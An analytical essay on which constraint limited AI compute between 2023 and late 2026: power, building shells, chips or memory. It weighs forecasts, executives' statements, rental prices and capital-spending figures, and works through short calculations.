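Epoch AI concluded that power would probably bind first and chip manufacturing second. The ranges for the two overlap heavily, so this was a best guess about a close contest. To estimate the power needed, it started from Meta's 27 MW and a run 5,000 times as large. It then allowed for chips that do four times as much work per watt, simpler arithmetic that doubles efficiency, and training runs that last three times as long:

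27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 GW, which Epoch AI rounds to 6 GW

Two years later, builders have added power much faster than the forecast assumed. The forecast started from 3 GW at North American AI data centers at the end of 2023 and projected growth of about 47% a year, which would give 9.5 GW by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's own database listed 15.7 GW of IT power worldwide, perhaps half of the true total. If it is half, and the United States has 55% of the world's compute (Morgan Stanley's figure), then the United States has about 17 GW.

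Colossus 2, the largest campus, is also ahead of schedule. Its 1.25 GW of IT power is already within the range for 2030. If the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5 GW in mid-2028.

None of this proves the forecast's ranking of constraints wrong. Chip production has grown quickly too, and a forecast about 2030 can't be proved wrong in 2026. The forecast also concerned one company getting enough power for one training run, while the shortages of 2025 and 2026 affected everything AI companies do. It was most clearly wrong about how fast power would grow. Epoch AI had acknowledged that a company willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could get much more power, and by December 2025 it was arguing that most people overestimated the power problem.

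### 2025: chips without a powered building

At the start of November 2025, the podcast host Brad Gerstner asked Nadella whether he agreed with Huang that there was no chance of a compute glut in the next two or three years. Nadella replied that Microsoft's biggest problem was getting power and finishing buildings fast enough near power sources. He said his problem at the time was having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He blamed a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings that already have the power and water they need.

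A warm shell is a finished building with a power supply, and Nadella didn't say which part was late. His remark became famous as a statement about electricity, as in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*, but another power plant would not have helped if a building lacked its switchgear.

Nadella had a reason to blame late construction, since he was asked about a glut and weak demand would have been a less comfortable answer. But he also admitted that Microsoft had bought chips it could not use, which reflects badly on its planning. His remark is therefore the best evidence of idle chips in the period, though he gave no number and may have meant only a few weeks of stock.

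Other companies were less specific in the earnings-call comments that Stratechery collected that autumn. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand had again exceeded supply, even though the company had opened more capacity. Amazon's chief executive said the company was earning money from capacity as fast as it could add it. Google had sped up server deployment and construction but still expected supply to stay tight through 2026. Zuckerberg said that Meta kept needing more compute than it had planned for, even when the plan had seemed aggressive.

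Stratechery read these comments as evidence of a chip shortage, in light of what Wei later heard from his customers. The comments fit Nadella's account equally well, because all four companies described a shortage of running compute without saying which input was missing.

Evidence from building sites supports Nadella. In December 2025, The Information reported that the Texas grid could supply only eight buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus until new transmission lines were ready, although Oracle had talked of as many as 20. Transformers were so hard to get that an OpenAI manager said the company had almost considered assembling its own. Large gas turbines took five to seven years to arrive, and makers of small ones were almost sold out until 2028. One architect of private power plants estimated that developers had started work on up to 4 GW of such plants that year.

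Compute prices suggest that the problem Nadella described was more severe at Microsoft than in the industry as a whole. A one-year contract for an H100 cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025, barely above the $1.65 at which Latent Space had calculated that an owner would start losing money. If powered buildings had been very scarce across the market, chips already running in one should have rented for much more. The low rent doesn't contradict Nadella, because an old H100 is a poor substitute for a large cluster of new chips.

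### Early 2026: chips and memory

By March 2026 the same contract cost $2.35, up 38% in five months. Chiam and colleagues wrote that the industry was now "firmly in the silicon shortage phase", after earlier shortages of packaging and data-center power. They had asked every neocloud they knew for a small cluster and found that customers had already taken all the capacity. Anthropic had added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February, and Chiam and colleagues thought it would have added more with more compute.

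Most of this evidence shows that compute in operation had become scarce, which a lack of buildings could also have caused. The evidence of a chip shortage in particular is narrower. TSMC had refused most of Google's request for more wafers, and TSMC's customers had told Wei in January that silicon was the bottleneck.

In the same month, Musk told an audience in Davos that China did not face the limits holding back American production, and he called its growth in electricity "tremendous". Tesla, which sells solar panels, was hoping to expand American solar capacity by 100 GW, according to Fortune. Musk and the chipmaker that passed on complaints about chips were both talking about constraints related to their own products.

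The disagreement continued into the summer. In early June, Morgan Stanley described memory chips as scarce goods that suppliers were rationing, with priority for cloud companies and other high-value buyers (Liang (2026), *AI demand is turning memory chips into rationed assets, Morgan Stanley says*). Two weeks later, Gulf News ran an article by Hilotin headlined *AI's biggest bottleneck is no longer chips — it is electricity*. Both views can be right, because rationing shifts much of a memory shortage onto makers of phones and PCs. An AI company with priority may get its memory and still lack a powered building.

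In July, Morgan Stanley predicted that the next bottlenecks for AI hardware would be energy, data-center capacity and manufacturing capacity, Wallstreetcn reported. The list covers both chips and the data centers that house them, so almost any later shortage would have fit it.

### Autumn 2026: more chips than places to put them

On August 29, Musk wrote that about 15 GW of the AI compute produced in 2027 could not be turned on that year, citing a "consensus estimate" without saying whose it was. He added that the problem was harder than finding power, because builders also needed transformers, wiring, liquid cooling, huge chillers and complex networking (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle*, 2026). In October, *SpaceX pushes AI scaling into industrial realm* (Yu, 2026) also described power equipment as the limiting factor.

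That month's most quoted warning came from Morgan Stanley's analysts, who wrote that the industry was making more semiconductors than it had places to put them. They based this on a calculated power shortfall of about a third through 2028. Bryant treated the two warnings as similar, but Morgan Stanley emphasized electricity, while Musk emphasized the equipment that delivers it and removes the resulting heat. Neither had counted idle chips in 2026.

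Musk's figure may be less alarming than it looks. Chips made in the last months of any year normally start work in the next one. Patel expects the world to add about 50 GW of compute in 2027. If chipmakers produce that much at a steady rate, and each chip takes four months to go from sale to use, as Epoch AI assumed for Huawei's chips, then:

50 GW × 4 ÷ 12 = about 17 GW made in 2027 but not running until 2028

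That is slightly more than Musk's 15 GW, even with no unusual delay. A two-month lag would explain only about 8 GW, so his warning could still describe a real surplus if he had already excluded ordinary delivery times. It is unclear from his post whether he had.

Musk also gains if other companies believe they will have nowhere to put their chips. SpaceX rents finished compute to Google and Anthropic, which he named as examples when he warned of a 2027 power shortage, and is building its own power plants (Jin (2026), in *SpaceX строит собственные электростанции*). It also wants to put processors in orbit, which makes more sense if sites on the ground are scarce.

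SpaceX's plans could change the size of the surplus. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the company raised its plan for 2027 from 10 GW to about 13 GW in two months. They had identified more than 9 GW of this capacity, of which 3.6 GW was under construction in early November. If the consensus estimate left out SpaceX's sites, those sites could house most of the 15 GW. But 13 GW is about ten times the IT power of Colossus 2, and SpaceX will add to the surplus if it orders the chips and misses its dates.

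#### The $350 billion

AI companies have nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in service, according to Wallstreetcn. That figure may include half-finished buildings, transformers waiting for installation and chips that arrived the week before, so it doesn't measure how many chips are sitting idle. A growing industry always has a lot of money tied up in such assets.

Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt at $14 billion for the building and $30 billion for computing hardware. Suppose a company pays for the building evenly over 18 months, so that the average dollar waits nine months, and buys the hardware three months before it opens:

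average wait = (14 × 9 + 30 × 3) ÷ 44 = about 4.9 months

The 14 largest operators are spending nearly $750 billion in 2026, or $62.5 billion a month. Even with no delays, 4.9 months of that spending would account for about $310 billion of the $350 billion. The remaining $40 billion would buy hardware for a little over 1 GW, but hardware arriving one month earlier than assumed would also explain it. The $350 billion is therefore about what a construction boom would produce without delays. A count of chips in storage would be far more informative about whether there are delays.

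Wallstreetcn also reports that Nvidia, in its latest financial filing, lists shortages of land, power, buildings or capital as a risk to its results. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that customers have already run out of space. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee in Ohio is better evidence that it takes the problem seriously.

#### The evidence by December

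The strongest sign of an actual surplus is The Information's report of unsold Nvidia servers late in the year. A lack of buildings still explains the unsold servers better than weak demand does, because most rental prices had not fallen, but one week of prices is too little evidence to be sure.

A surplus may not be visible at a hyperscaler that buys servers late, as Amazon does. If it postpones an order, the surplus appears at a server maker or as spare production capacity. Microsoft's experience in 2025 shows that postponing orders doesn't always work, perhaps because a company that does so during a shortage may lose its place in the queue.

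TSMC was still describing a chip shortage in early December, when its CEO, Wei, jokingly blamed ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, which make the machines in its fabs (TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026)). TSMC benefits from appearing oversubscribed, but a chipmaker can be short of wafers for 2027 and 2028 even if there is nowhere to install some finished servers this winter.

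### Replacement, near-ties and sales talk

Between 2023 and 2026, one shortage may have replaced another, several inputs may have stayed close to limiting delivery at the same time, or people may have blamed whichever constraint suited them.

Between 2023 and 2024, a shortage of large sites largely replaced the chip shortage as the binding constraint. The wait for an H100 fell from as much as 11 months to two or three, and companies then began to struggle to find large sites, partly because the additional chips needed more power. A year's production of H100s needed about 2.7 GW in 2023, which existing data centers and planned additions could mostly absorb. By late 2026, TSMC's N3 wafers could supply roughly 28–41 GW of accelerators a year if there was enough memory. That is at least ten times the 2023 figure, and the industry will not automatically have enough sites for it.

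The constraint moved from chips to power and then back to chips in early 2026, probably because some shortages take longer to fix than others. TSMC could expand packaging substantially within a year or two. A data-center building takes one to two years, a chip fab two to three, and an American grid connection four on average. Companies respond to each shortage when they notice it, so the added capacity arrives at different times. Sites that developers started during the power scare of 2024 began opening in 2025 and 2026, but TSMC had not yet added the fabs it held off building in 2023 and 2024.

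From late 2025 on, two or more nearly equal constraints explain the evidence better than a single one. Microsoft had chips but lacked buildings to put them in, while Google could not get all the chips it wanted. In June 2026, there was good evidence that both memory and electricity were scarce.

Self-interest explains much of why people emphasize different constraints, but less of why the binding constraint itself changed. Musk warned about electricity or electrical equipment in 2024, January 2026 and August 2026, regardless of conditions in the chip market. Morgan Stanley could truthfully stress memory to one group of investors and power to another. Bryant adds that some experts think bottlenecks help the whole AI boom because they keep computing capacity from outgrowing demand and let nearly all its suppliers charge more.

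SemiAnalysis is harder to judge, because it named packaging in 2023, data centers in 2024 and silicon in 2026. It sells data on all three, so it had no obvious reason to favor one, but it does gain from finding new bottlenecks to analyze. Statements that hurt the speaker are more useful evidence. Liu blamed TSMC's own packaging, and Nadella admitted that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in. Stored wafers and long waits supported Liu's account. The state of building sites gives Nadella's account good support, but rents do not.

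### Three true answers in one quarter

In the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI faced different constraints because they had made different bets. Microsoft had bought more GPUs than its powered buildings could take. Google was short of chips because it had asked TSMC for more wafers after Nvidia had placed firm orders. OpenAI had signed contracts for more compute than it could pay for.

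Trading could have solved only part of this. An owner of idle Nvidia chips can rent them out or resell them, as some H100 buyers did in 2024, but only if someone else has an empty hall with suitable power and cooling. Microsoft's idle GPUs also could not have met Google's need for TPUs, and selling them would have left Microsoft short of chips when its own buildings opened.

The three companies were also talking about different years. Nadella meant chips Microsoft already owned. Google wanted wafers for chips that would reach data centers in 2026. OpenAI was negotiating for capacity that would mostly open in 2027 or later. Executives surveyed that quarter would have named three different bottlenecks, even if they had all answered honestly and correctly.
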